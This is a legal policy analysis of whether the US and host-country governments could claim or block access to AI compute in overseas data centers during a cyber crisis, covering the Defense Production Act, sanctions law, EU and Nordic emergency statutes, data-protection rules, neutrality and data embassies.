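American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States, and general words such as "any" and "every" are not enough to extend it abroad. In *Foley Bros. v. Filardo* (1949), an American cook working for an American contractor in Iraq and Iran claimed overtime under a law that covered "every contract" to which the US government was a party. The Supreme Court held that the law did not apply there. Because the case involved an American company working abroad for the US government, it makes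 it harder to argue that the Defense Production Act reaches such work.

*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) sets out the modern two-step test. A court first asks whether the statute gives a clear, affirmative indication that it applies abroad. If not, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning what it is chiefly concerned with, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. If it did, the case counts as domestic, even if other conduct took place abroad.

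Title I would very probably fail the first step. It doesn't mention orders abroad, and the Act's stated purposes include maintaining the "domestic industrial base". The government could answer that national defense extends worldwide and that the Act explicitly supports aid to foreign nations. But the support for foreign aid is weak evidence that Congress meant to command factories overseas, because the government can provide that aid with goods made in the United States.

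The Bureau of Industry and Security has taken the same view of its own regulation, telling companies that the system "has no legal authority outside the United States". The duty to accept rated orders depends on where a company or facility is located, regardless of who owns it. A Dutch cloud company with a data center in New Jersey must accept rated orders there, while an American company's subsidiary or facility abroad need not. An American supplier also cannot pass a rating on to a foreign one. For supplies from Canada and 17 other countries, which do not include Ireland, the Bureau refers buyers to officials who can ask for help under arrangements with those governments.

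A president could try to change the regulation or bypass it with an order based directly on the statute. Courts would then have to interpret the statute themselves and would not be bound by the Bureau's view. But the government would have trouble explaining why companies could no longer refuse after telling them for years that they could.

### An American company's own site abroad

The government's case is strongest when no foreign company owns or runs the chips. Suppose the American cloud company owns the Dublin chips directly, without an Irish subsidiary, and runs them from Seattle. The government sends a rated order for compute to Seattle. The company's American sites are full of other rated work, and only Dublin has spare chips.

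The government would argue that this is a domestic case. Title I governs which customer a company serves first, and the company makes that decision in Seattle. It also receives the order and enters the commands there, and it delivers the results to an American customer. In *WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018), the Supreme Court let a patent owner recover profits lost abroad, because the infringer's relevant conduct, supplying components from the United States, was domestic. On this view, the Dublin chips are only a means of filling the order.

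The company would answer that Title I requires it to perform the contract as well as set priorities, and that the performance takes place in Dublin, where the chips run and the German carmaker loses its computing time. It could also cite the Bureau's statement, in its training course, that a US company's facility abroad is not subject to the regulation. A judge would be reluctant to convict anyone of willfully breaking a rule that the government had publicly said did not apply.

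The company would probably win under the current regulation. If the president changed the regulation, the outcome would be harder to predict, because no court has decided what the focus of Title I is or whether a company must use machines abroad to fill a rated order it received at home.

The government may be able to benefit from the Dublin site more easily by taking chips in Virginia, where its authority is clear, and leaving the company to move the displaced American customers to Dublin. This would avoid applying US law in Ireland, and the company would have a commercial reason to make the move. It works only if Dublin has free chips and the customers can run their work there.

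### A separately incorporated subsidiary

The government's position is weaker in the original Dublin example, where an Irish subsidiary owns the chips. The Bureau's answers cover almost exactly this situation. A foreign subsidiary is free to ignore a rated order passed on by its American parent. If it honors the order because of company policy, the Bureau calls that "a business decision". The subsidiary then does not get the Act's protection from lawsuits, so the German carmaker could sue it for breach of contract.

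The government's best argument is that it could instead order the parent, in Seattle, to instruct the subsidiary's managers, vote its shares or replace its directors. The parent is an American company, and its part of this would take place inside the United States.

American law normally treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate companies, and when Congress wants a law to disregard that separation, it says so explicitly. In 1991 the Supreme Court held, in *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.*, that a ban on employment discrimination did not protect an American working for an American company in Saudi Arabia. Congress amended the law the same year to cover American citizens working abroad and foreign companies that American employers control. The Defense Production Act has no similar provision for foreign companies under American control.

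No court has decided whether Title I lets the government order a parent company to use its control over a foreign subsidiary. The closest dispute, the Microsoft Ireland case, concerned data and ended without a Supreme Court ruling because Congress changed the law first. A request may be more useful than an order here. In 2020, 3M brought in masks from its overseas operations after the government asked.

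### A foreign host with American-owned chips

An Irish company might instead run a data center in Ireland with chips owned by an American investor. The US government has no Title I power over the Irish company itself. If the company also has an office or a data center in the United States, it must accept rated orders for what it supplies there, but not for its machines in Ireland.

Whether an order can reach the American owner depends largely on its contract with the host. If the Irish company supplies only space, power and cooling, while the owner controls the chips from Seattle and rents out computing time, the owner is in effect the operator, and the same arguments apply as for an American company's own site abroad. The government might even have slightly more success in practice, because the owner can reassign the chips without asking the host.

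If the owner has leased the chips to the Irish company for three years, the government gets very little. The owner would argue that it leases hardware rather than selling computing, and so may refuse an order for a service it doesn't provide. The government could reply that the owner can use whatever rights the lease gives it, such as a right to take the chips back. But a rated order requires a supplier to put one customer ahead of another. Making a lessor repossess its equipment in a foreign country goes much further, and no court has held that a rated order can require it. If it complied, the owner would also face an Irish claim for breach of the lease, and section 707 would not bind an Irish court.

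The United States has about seven times as much AI compute at home as American companies operate abroad, so the government would need these arguments mainly if its domestic orders could not free enough chips.

### The emergency economic powers act

Another emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, plainly covers American companies' dealings abroad. It is the basis for most US sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He can then control transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, as long as the property, or the person dealing in it, is subject to US jurisdiction. The Dublin chips would qualify, since an Irish company owns them and a German one rents them.

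| | Defense Production Act, Title I | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A written finding that a program promotes national defense | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad |
| Usual demand | Serve the government first | Stop dealing with a named country, company or person |
| Reach over US companies | Their operations in the United States | Usually their foreign branches too, but not their separately incorporated subsidiaries |
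| Maximum criminal penalty | $10,000 and one year in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison |

The sanctions law is well suited to denying foreigners computing power, because a company only has to refuse them service. Since 2015 the Treasury has been able to use it to freeze the property of foreign hackers, and an American cloud company must then stop serving them wherever its machines are. In January 2021 an executive order under the same law directed the Commerce Department to draft rules that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and let the department restrict some of those customers' accounts. Sanctions usually don't bind American companies' foreign subsidiaries, which don't count as US persons, but the government has extended its sanctions on Iran and Cuba to foreign companies that Americans own or control.

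The law could plausibly also support direction. It lets the president "direct and compel" the "use" of foreign-owned property, and those words could describe an order to run a government model on the Dublin chips. The government has previously used the law to make companies act. To settle the hostage crisis with Iran in 1981, it ordered American banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*.

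But moving a hostile government's money is very different from making a company work for the US government on an ally's soil. Under this law, the president may take title to foreign property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only if the property belongs to those he finds responsible. The German carmaker and the Irish subsidiary had no part in any attack. The law also has no system of rated orders, delivery dates or priorities among customers, so the government would have to create one during the crisis. And in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law's power to "regulate" imports did not include the power to impose tariffs, which suggests that the justices would be wary of finding another large power in its general wording. No court has decided whether the law allows the government to direct compute.

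A contract signed before the emergency would avoid most of these problems. If the cloud company agreed to supply computing time from Dublin on request, and its Irish subsidiary signed too, the US government could rely on their promise without needing a statute that applies in Ireland. But it would still be one of the site's customers, and the Irish government might want the same chips.

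## How host governments can claim the compute first

A government has authority over the building, chips and staff of any data center in its country, whoever owns it. But legislators wrote most emergency laws with fuel, food and trucks in mind, and many of those laws only arguably cover computing time. There is no public record of a government using any of the requisition or priority powers below to take over a data center's computing.

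### The European Union's emergency act

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), which has applied since May 2026, grew out of the shortages and border closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its preamble mentions large-scale cyberattacks as another crisis that might call for it. The act's "priority-rated requests" sound like American rated orders but are much weaker.

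The European Commission can make such a request only after the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, activates an emergency mode that the Commission has proposed. The mode lasts up to six months at a time, and the Council lists the goods and services that the crisis has made essential. If a listed good is in severe and persistent shortage and nothing else in the act would help, the Commission can ask a company established in the EU to put the supply of that good ahead of its other business. The company "remains free to refuse that request". It can be fined up to €100,000, but only if it accepts and then fails to deliver, deliberately or through gross negligence.

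A company that accepts gets a fair price, which must account for the business it gives up. It also gets protection from claims under contracts governed by a member state's law. If this applied to the Dublin site, the German carmaker could not sue over its lost computing time under a contract governed by German law, but it could under one governed by New York law.

But the Commission cannot make such a request for computing time, because the requests cover only goods. The act also excludes semiconductors, which fall under the EU's Chips Act of 2023. Priority orders under that law go to chip factories and do not cover chips already running in a data center. The Council could list cloud computing as an essential service, but the Commission could then do little more than recommend that member states share it, or buy it for them if at least two asked. Buying is probably more useful, though the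 Commission would be buying as an ordinary customer.

The act may matter more for the limits it puts on member states. During the emergency mode, they cannot ban exports of listed goods or services to one another, or discriminate against EU companies based on where in the Union they are registered. If cloud computing were on the list, Finland could not stop a Finnish data center from serving Germany, but it could still cut off customers in the United States as far as the act is concerned. The act leaves national security to the member states, so a government might avoid these limits by calling its restriction a security measure.

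### Five countries' emergency laws

The stronger powers are in national law. Finland has the Emergency Powers Act, Sweden a requisition act from 1978, Norway a 2011 act on business preparedness, and Britain the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004. Ireland has emergency provisions in its constitution but apparently no standing law suited to requisitioning compute.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Compensation | Computing services |
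|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | An attack, or a very serious threat to vital services | The government with the president, subject to parliament | Full damages as a rule | Arguably covered |
| Sweden | War, danger of war, or extraordinary conditions caused by war | The government, or automatically in war | Yes | Probably covered |
| Norway | A supply crisis, including in peacetime | The responsible ministry | Yes | Covered, since the law includes services |
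| Ireland | For special constitutional protection, war or armed rebellion | Parliament, by passing a law | Depends on the new law | Depends on the new law |
| Britain | A threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Ministers, subject to parliament | Optional under the act | Probably covered |

### Finland

Finland's *Emergency Powers Act* (2011) lists the emergencies in which the government may use it, which since 2022 have included threats to "ICT services or information systems" that support health care, energy, payments or transport. The threat must paralyze vital functions "substantially and on a large scale" or be comparably serious in some other way, and the authorities must be unable to control it with their ordinary powers. A cyberattack that closed most of the country's hospitals would probably qualify.

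Finland's government declares the emergency together with the president and issues a decree stating which powers it will use. Parliament normally considers the decree before the powers take effect. If waiting would do serious harm, the government can use them immediately for up to three months. It must still send the decree to parliament within a week, and parliament may repeal it. Finland declared emergency conditions twice during the COVID-19 pandemic.

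The closest thing in the act to an American rated order is a rule on rationing. Sellers must "keep available against purchase authorisations" any goods named in a government decree that they would normally sell to businesses or public bodies. Regional authorities then decide which buyers get an authorization. It is unclear whether computing time counts as "goods". The act's definition of consumer goods includes services, which suggests that the word has a broad meaning, but this rule concerns sales to businesses and public bodies, and no court seems to have considered the question. If the broad reading is right, Finland could make a cloud company hold computing time for hospitals. The company could still argue that the rule does not cover chips it uses only for itself.

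The Ministry of Transport and Communications can also make a company "grant access rights to software, a terminal device, an information system" and certain other equipment, either to an authority or to someone the authority chooses. A cluster of AI chips is almost certainly an information system. But the access must be essential for maintaining the network and communications services that vital functions depend on. Checking a mobile operator's software for flaws would fit that purpose, but checking a hospital's patient records system probably would not, unless the same flaws endangered the network. The provision covers access to machines but does not mention the work of the engineers who run them.

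The Finnish Defence Forces have broader powers, but only during an armed attack, an attack of comparable severity, or a considerable threat of either. They can take possession of buildings and any "items essential for increasing and maintaining defence readiness", which could well include servers. They can also require companies to provide "provisioning, accommodation, repair, maintenance, construction and other equivalent services". Running AI models isn't much like feeding or housing troops, so the case for demanding computing as a service is weaker than the case for taking the machines.

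The Finnish act entitles anyone who suffers damage from these measures to compensation from the state, if no other law provides it. Both a carmaker that lost its rented chips and the company that owned them could claim. The state normally pays in full, but it can instead pay a "reasonable" amount if the damage is minor, or if the scale of the damage or the state of public finances makes that essential.

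These rules may soon change. The Finnish government submitted a new Emergency Powers Act to parliament on November 5, 2026, and the bill was still under consideration a few days later (Teige, *Finland's Crisis Powers*, 2026). The government had sent an earlier draft, *Government proposal to Parliament for a Emergency Powers Act* (2025), to the European Commission under a procedure for rules on online services, so it evidently expected some of the draft to bind companies that provide those services. That draft would have required telecom operators to give certain customers priority.

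Finland may also get more say over data centers before they are built. It has not required a permit to establish one, but Uusitalo (2026), in *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi*, reported in July that a draft law would require permits for foreign investors' projects. If the final law allows the government to attach conditions to permits, it could require emergency access, which would be much simpler than resolving a dispute over the meaning of "goods" during a cyberattack.

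### Sweden and Norway

Sweden's requisition act covers property and services that the country's defense or its civilian population cannot do without. It applies automatically if Sweden is at war. The government can also activate it when there is a danger of war, or in extraordinary conditions caused by a war abroad. An attack by a state at war with one of Sweden's neighbors might meet these conditions, but an attack by ordinary criminals would not, however severe it was. The government would therefore need at least a good idea of who was responsible before it could use the act.

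Norway's business preparedness act is a better fit for the cyber crisis because it does not depend on war. It is meant to deal with shortages in a crisis, including those caused by a sudden rise in demand, and it allows some users to be given priority in the supply of goods and services. If every hospital and port rushed to rent the same chips, that would cause a shortage of this kind. The act relies on cooperation with companies where possible, but the authorities can also give binding orders, and companies are entitled to compensation. A separate Norwegian law from 1951 covers military requisitions.

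Norway has also regulated data centers directly since January 2025, when a new electronic communications act required their operators to register and to maintain adequate security and preparedness. Registration gives no one a right to the chips, but it lets the government know which operators to contact. This is useful because the region has most of Europe's AI compute and many of its sites are new.

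### Ireland and Britain

Ireland's constitution gives parliament unusual freedom in an emergency, because courts generally cannot strike down a law whose declared purpose is to secure public safety and preserve the state "in time of war or armed rebellion". This can include a war Ireland is not part of, if both houses resolve that the war has created a national emergency affecting the state's vital interests. During the Second World War, parliament used this provision to pass an act that let the government control much of the economy by order, but the act lapsed in 1946.

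A criminal cyberattack is neither a war nor a rebellion. When ransomware crippled the Irish health service in May 2021, the government brought in the police, soldiers and private security firms, but did not requisition anyone's computers. To take over the Dublin site today, it would probably have to pass an ordinary law, which the owners could challenge under the constitution's protection of private property. Parliament could act quickly, as it did in March 2020, when it passed its first COVID-19 emergency law within days. The American government might do best to ask the Irish government for help, but the Irish government has no existing power to take the chips.

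British ministers could act under an existing law, the Civil Contingencies Act. It defines an emergency to include events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, such as by disrupting health services, energy supplies or communications. The monarch, on ministers' advice, can then make emergency regulations, or a senior minister can make them if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate, and other laws must be inadequate. They lapse after seven days unless parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

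The regulations may provide for the "requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)", which would cover the chips. They may also require a person or company to perform a function, which would plausibly cover running a job on the chips. Ministers would find it hard to take property without compensation, because the regulations must respect human rights law, which protects property. The regulations can create offenses punishable by up to three months in prison. No British government has used this part of the act, even during the pandemic, when ministers relied on other legislation.

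### Cutting the electricity

A host government can usually limit a data center's electricity more easily than it can requisition computing time. Cutting off the power denies everyone the use of the site, including the government, but a government that can grant exceptions to power limits has some influence over what the site does.

Under the Finnish act, for example, the government may restrict electricity use in an emergency, or "completely prohibit" it for purposes that are not essential for security of supply. It could in principle let a data center run hospital software but not train a commercial chatbot. But emergency measures must be essential and proportionate to their purpose. If Finland had plenty of electricity and used the ban only to get hold of chips, the operator would have good grounds to challenge it.

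Finland can also give each customer an electricity quota, set as a percentage of its normal annual consumption. The grid company bases the quota on the previous calendar year, so if a data center had doubled its consumption since then, an 80% quota would cover only 40% of its current use. Customers who exceed their quota pay a surcharge of three times the average retail price. Suppose that price is 10 euro cents per kilowatt-hour and each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. The surcharge would then be 45 cents per chip per hour. That is less than a quarter of an assumed rent of $2, so many operators would pay it.

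If these measures do not save enough to keep the grid working, the grid company may temporarily switch customers off. It needs a compelling reason to cut off a user that is important for security of supply, so data center operators have an incentive to take on public work before an emergency.

Grid operators in all three Nordic countries can also order disconnections in an ordinary power shortage, without an emergency decree:

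- In Finland, the national operator, Fingrid, can tell local grid companies to cut off customers in rotation.
- In Sweden, Svenska kraftnät can order local companies to shed load, and a national plan ranks users by their importance to society.
- In Norway, Statnett can disconnect load to protect the grid, and some large users have accepted connections on the condition that the grid company may cut their supply when capacity is short.

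Ireland has more reason than most countries to plan for an electricity shortage, because data centers used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. In a serious shortage, the national grid operator, EirGrid, can tell large users to cut their consumption before it disconnects households. Data centers can often respond by starting their backup generators, which keep the chips working until the fuel runs out.

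Ireland's rules for connecting new data centers to the grid have become much stricter. Since 2021, grid operators have considered whether a proposed data center is in a congested area, whether it can supply its own power and whether it can cut its demand on request. In December 2025, the energy regulator required new data centers to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the capacity they request. This equipment must take part in the wholesale electricity market so that it also supports the grid. The centers must eventually meet 80% of their annual demand from additional renewable sources in Ireland.

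These rules are meant to protect the electricity supply, and they give the government no right to computing time. They may weaken the government's control over new sites, because a data center with enough generation of its own might be able to keep running after EirGrid cut it off. To shut the site down, the government would then have to cut off its fuel too.

### Washington and Helsinki on the same day

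Suppose the American cloud company from the Dublin example also has a site with 10,000 AI chips near Helsinki. A Finnish subsidiary owns the chips, the company uses 2,000 of them itself, and the German carmaker rents the other 8,000. A cyberattack then shuts down hospitals in both Finland and the United States and begins to spread through Finland's mobile networks. On the same day, each government demands the whole site for a month.

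Helsinki is seven hours ahead of Washington, so the Finnish order may well arrive first, but which order arrives first makes no legal difference. Finland declares emergency conditions and puts its powers into effect at once. The transport ministry orders the subsidiary to give the national cybersecurity authorities access to the cluster to look for flaws in the mobile networks' software. For the hospitals, the government issues a decree rationing computing time and hopes the courts will agree that computing time counts as a good.

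The US government sends a rated order under the Defense Production Act to the company's headquarters in Seattle. The Act probably does not reach the Finnish chips, so the company risks little by declining to use them to fill the order. An order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would carry heavier penalties, but it is also doubtful that it would reach a foreign subsidiary's compute. The company might worry more about losing government contracts, as Anthropic did.

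Refusing the Finnish government is more dangerous, mainly because the subsidiary must obey an order immediately, even while it appeals, unless a court suspends the order, and the police must help the authorities enforce it. The site's managers also live in Finland, and the company presumably wants to keep doing business there. A person who fails to give access to an information system faces only a fine, unless another law sets a heavier penalty, but breaking the rationing rules falls under the criminal code and can lead to prison.

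Finland can also stop the US government from using the site, even without a blocking statute (a law that forbids companies to obey certain foreign orders). The transport ministry can tell telecom operators to suspend connections to a particular country, which would make it hard for engineers in Seattle to use the machines. Once the government has rationed a good, it can also require a permit to export that good. If computing time counts as a good, selling it to the US government is arguably an export.

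But keeping the US government out would not be enough to run the Finnish job. If the operator's passwords and software are in Seattle, and the US government forbids the company to share them, the cluster could sit idle while hospitals in both countries remain closed. A requisition order to the subsidiary might not solve this, although France used one against an American company's subsidiary in 1982.

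The operator's safest course is to give the Finnish government the site and find chips for the US government in the United States. If each Finnish chip equals one H100, the whole site has less than a thousandth of the computing power of the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States, so the US government would lose little by agreeing. The company could claim compensation from Finland for its losses there, and the Defense Production Act would protect it from customers' claims over the American chips. If the company gave the Finnish chips to the US government instead, the carmaker could sue the subsidiary.

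The two governments might also share the site. Finland may take only what it needs, so if 6,000 chips were enough to check the mobile networks and hospitals, it could agree to let the company use the other 4,000 for Washington. The carmaker would still lose its 8,000 chips, and it could expect Finland to compensate it only for the chips Finland had taken.

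## How host-country law can block or admit a foreign order

Suppose the Irish government makes no claim on the Dublin data center in the cyber crisis, leaving only the American order. The cloud company in Seattle decides to comply, whether or not US law requires it to, and tells its Irish subsidiary to clear the German carmaker's work off 8,000 chips for a month. An Irish court would almost certainly not enforce the order, because courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' public laws, but that doesn't matter if the company obeys willingly. Only a law in Ireland that forbids the company to carry out the order could block it, and the European laws best known for resisting foreign orders mostly protect data rather than computing time.

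### Orders for data and orders for work

An order for data requires the operator to hand over something a customer has stored, such as the carmaker's engineering designs. An order for work requires the operator to stop one job and run another. The carmaker loses a month of computing, but the operator doesn't have to show the carmaker's files to anyone. It saves the half-finished job to storage, clears the chips' memory and loads the government's model.

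| Law | What it restricts | Effect on an order to displace the carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| EU Blocking Statute | Obeying certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran | None, unless the EU lists the US law behind the order |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 48 | Foreign orders to disclose or transfer personal data | None, if the data stays where it is |
| Data Act, Article 32 | Foreign governments' access to other data held in the EU | None, if the US government cannot read the data |
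| Data-localization duties | Moving certain data elsewhere | Does not stop the order, but may leave the displaced work with nowhere to go |
| Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | Foreign disruption of cloud services for public bodies | None for a private carmaker |

### The EU's Blocking Statute

The EU's Blocking Statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), responded to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It covers every company incorporated in the EU, including European subsidiaries of American companies, and people who work in the EU. They may not comply with the foreign laws it lists, even "by deliberate omission", unless the European Commission authorizes compliance because refusing would do serious damage. Anyone harmed by those laws can sue whoever caused the harm and recover damages from that party's assets in the EU, including its shares in European companies.

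If the statute applied in Dublin, the carmaker might therefore be able to pursue the American parent's shares in its Irish subsidiary. But the list contains only US measures on Cuba and Iran, according to the European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?*. It does not include the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as a whole, although it includes the main US sanctions regulations on Iran, which are based on the latter act.

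The Commission can add a law to the list, but the addition normally takes effect only after the European Parliament and the Council have had two months to object. Either can extend that period by four months. If both say they will not object, the addition can take effect sooner, so the EU could in theory act within days.

Recent experience suggests that the EU would not activate its Blocking Statute quickly. On October 9, 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the war crimes court in The Hague. Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) urged the European Commission to activate the statute before a temporary US license expired. The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warned of risks to the banks and technology companies that serve the court. In November, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja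 Kallas, called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported in *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* that on December 4, eight weeks after the sanctions, the EU's justice commissioner still would not say whether the EU would use it. The EU had some reason to wait, since one of the US waivers runs until April 7, 2027, but a month-long computing job in Dublin would have finished within those eight weeks.

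Listing the Defense Production Act under the EU blocking statute would also leave a gap. The Irish subsidiary and its staff in Dublin could not legally help carry out the order, but the blocking statute does not cover its American parent, which is not incorporated in the EU. If engineers in Seattle could reassign the chips without help from Dublin, the parent would not break the blocking statute, though it would risk a damages claim.

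British law would suit this situation better. Under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, a minister can forbid anyone doing business in Britain from complying with a foreign trade measure that applies to conduct outside the foreign country and threatens British trading interests. The minister doesn't have to wait out a two-month objection period, and the ban can cover an American company's British branch as well as its British subsidiary. A US order to displace customers in London would arguably qualify. Ireland apparently has no equivalent law.

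### Personal and other data

Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, covers foreign orders to "transfer or disclose personal data". An EU country may recognize or enforce such an order only if it is based on an international agreement, though the company may have other lawful grounds for a transfer. European privacy regulators finished their guidance on the article in June 2025. Its main point, according to The National Law Review's *EDPB Finalizes Guidelines on Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*, is that foreign authorities' decisions have no automatic effect in EU countries. Article 48 would apply if the US government asked for the names of the carmaker's drivers, but not if it asked only for the chips.

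Other parts of the regulation could affect how the company frees the chips. A cloud company that processes personal data for a customer must follow the customer's instructions and keep the data secure and available. Deleting the carmaker's driver records to make room would probably break those rules, but pausing the job and keeping the records in storage would be much easier to defend. The regulation would also cover the government's job if it included American patients' records, because the subsidiary would be processing them in Ireland.

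The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) has a similar rule for non-personal data, such as engineering designs. Article 32 requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data held in the EU if that would conflict with EU or member-state law. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *International governmental access to data* that the rule does not restrict data exchanges between companies.

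The carmaker probably could not use the Data Act's preamble to object to a US government job on the Dublin machines if the company encrypted the carmaker's files and ran the job separately. Under the preamble, providers should take reasonable measures to prevent access to "systems on which non-personal data are stored", and the carmaker could argue that the job amounts to such access. But those measures, such as encryption, are meant to keep governments away from the data.

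### Duties to keep data in one place

Data-localization rules require certain data to stay in a country or region. They could make the American order more expensive to carry out, because the company would have fewer places to send the displaced work, but they would not stop it.

A 2018 EU regulation bars member states from requiring non-personal data to stay on their territory, except for reasons of public security, so the carmaker could normally move its designs to Frankfurt or Virginia. Personal data it holds could move freely within the EU, and could go to American companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. A tenant with stricter obligations, such as a public hospital whose contract keeps patient records in the EU, might have to find chips in Europe. Europe has little AI compute, and many others would be looking for chips there in this crisis.

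The same problem can arise in reverse if the US government takes chips in Virginia and the cloud company tries to move its American customers to Dublin. US defense procurement rules generally require cloud contractors to keep the government's data in the United States unless an official approves another location. The company could move a retailer's work to Dublin but might have to leave a defense contractor's work in Virginia.

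### The carmaker's contract

Because little European law blocks the American order, the carmaker's best protection is its contract. It could ask a court to order the Irish subsidiary to keep providing the chips, or sue for its losses afterward. The American order would be a weak excuse for the subsidiary. Under the EU's rules on which country's law governs a contract, a court may take account of mandatory laws that make performance illegal in the country where it is due. Performance here is due in Ireland, where supplying the carmaker is legal.

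Many cloud contracts excuse a provider that cannot perform because of government action. The wording of the contract would determine whether this covers a foreign order with no legal force in Ireland, and the subsidiary would have a weaker claim to the excuse if it had chosen to comply.

However, a customer can choose to waive its rights under a contract. If the cloud company offered the carmaker a good price to give up its chips for a month and the carmaker accepted, none of the laws above would prevent the deal.

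### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

A proposed EU law may deal with disruption more directly. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, would set four levels of assurance for cloud services sold to public bodies. Members of the European Parliament presented a report on it on November 11, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). It was still a proposal on November 18, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated that day. The act would apply only a year after entering into force, so it cannot affect an emergency before December 2027.

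At level 2, an American-controlled provider would have to show that it had prevented the US government from reading its customers' data and from interrupting or degrading the service. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) require legal, technical and organizational measures for this, and the provider's staff and equipment would have to be in the EU. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that about a fifth of public-sector work should fall under this level, and that an American provider might have to largely separate its European operations from the rest of the company.

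Level 3 requires European ownership and control, except for providers from countries the Commission approves. A country with measures that can compel a provider to "degrade or disrupt" its service would not qualify. The United States would probably fail this test even if the Defense Production Act does not apply abroad, because its sanctions law can make American companies cut off foreign customers. Level 4 has no exception for approved countries, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

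If the Irish health service rented chips in Dublin under a level 2 contract, an operator that obeyed the American order and interrupted the service would risk fines, the loss of its approved status and a claim for compensation. The carmaker would get none of this protection, because the levels cover services for public bodies. Private companies in critical sectors could assess their own risks voluntarily, and the Commission could require some of them to do so.

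The act may have only a modest effect on the market. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect it to do more to preserve the status quo than to help European alternatives grow. The proposal also lets public bodies buy unapproved services in exceptional cases, such as when no adequate approved service exists or the cost would be disproportionate. Purchases of computing on large AI clusters might well qualify, since European companies run so few such clusters.

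### Neutrality

If the attacks turned out to be part of a war between the United States and another country, Ireland would also have to consider the law of neutrality. This law sets out what countries at war, known as belligerents, may do on the territory of countries that stay out of the war. It does not apply to attacks by ordinary criminals.

Under the main treaty, Hague Convention V of 1907, a belligerent may not set up a radio station or similar apparatus on neutral soil to communicate with its forces, and the neutral country must not allow it to. But the neutral country does not have to stop belligerents from using telegraph cables, telephone lines or radio equipment that it or private companies own. If it restricts their use, it must treat both sides alike. Ireland is not a party, but the convention's main rules are widely accepted as customary law, which binds Ireland anyway.

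Anyone can pay to use a public cloud, as with a telephone network, but an AI data center produces new information rather than just carrying messages. In a 1999 paper on information operations, the US Defense Department's general counsel found nothing in the convention to suggest that its exemption for communications also covers systems that generate information. On that reading, Ireland could not rely on the exemption if the US military used the Dublin chips to plan air strikes.

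The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia, applies the older rules to computer networks. It is influential but not binding. In the experts' view, belligerents may send military traffic through a neutral country over the public internet, but may not conduct hostile cyber operations from its territory. The neutral country may not knowingly allow such operations from infrastructure in its territory. If it fails to stop them, the other side may do what is necessary to counter them, including conducting its own cyber operations.

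Whether a job would violate Irish neutrality therefore depends largely on its purpose. Repairing American hospital software would be unlikely to, but searching for flaws in the enemy's power grid so that US forces could attack it probably would. The same model can do both, and finding a flaw in a widely used program can help either a defender or an attacker. Without access to the machines, the Irish government would find it hard to check which job was running.

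How the United States gets the chips also matters. The Hague Convention doesn't require neutral countries to stop private companies from selling even weapons to a belligerent, which suggests that an ordinary rental would be easier to defend than a takeover ordered by Washington. But exported weapons leave the neutral country before anyone uses them, while the Dublin chips would be used in Ireland.

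The carmaker probably could not use neutrality to get its chips back. In *Horgan v. An Taoiseach* (2003), a retired Irish army officer challenged the government's decision to let American troops pass through Shannon Airport on their way to Iraq. The High Court accepted that customary law forbids a neutral country from letting large numbers of a belligerent's troops cross its territory, but held that a citizen could not enforce that rule against the government. The Irish government and parliament would probably have the same freedom to decide about the data center.

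### Data embassies

A host state can also agree in advance to limit its own authority. Under a data embassy agreement, the host treats a facility, or the data inside it, as subject to another state's law. This requires a separate agreement because an ordinary embassy's legal immunity would not extend to a rented room in a commercial data center.

| | Estonia in Luxembourg | Bahrain | Saudi Arabia |
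|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty signed in 2017 | A 2018 decree-law | A draft law from 2025 |
| Who benefits | The Estonian government | Foreign customers of cloud services in Bahrain | Foreign governments, operators or customers, depending on the type of site |
| Who can end it | Either state, under the treaty's terms | Bahrain, by changing its law | Saudi Arabia, subject to any agreements it has signed |
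| Coverage | Data and machines | Data | Data, and arguably compute at some sites |

Estonia keeps copies of its most important records, including its population and land registers, in a data center in Betzdorf, Luxembourg. A treaty between the two countries bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the Estonian space without permission, and from searching or requisitioning anything in it. Luxembourg therefore could not take over the servers in an emergency, but the treaty gives Estonia no claim to anyone else's machines in the building. A similar treaty between the United States and Ireland could protect chips that the US government had already bought or leased in Dublin, but it would not help the government get the carmaker's chips.

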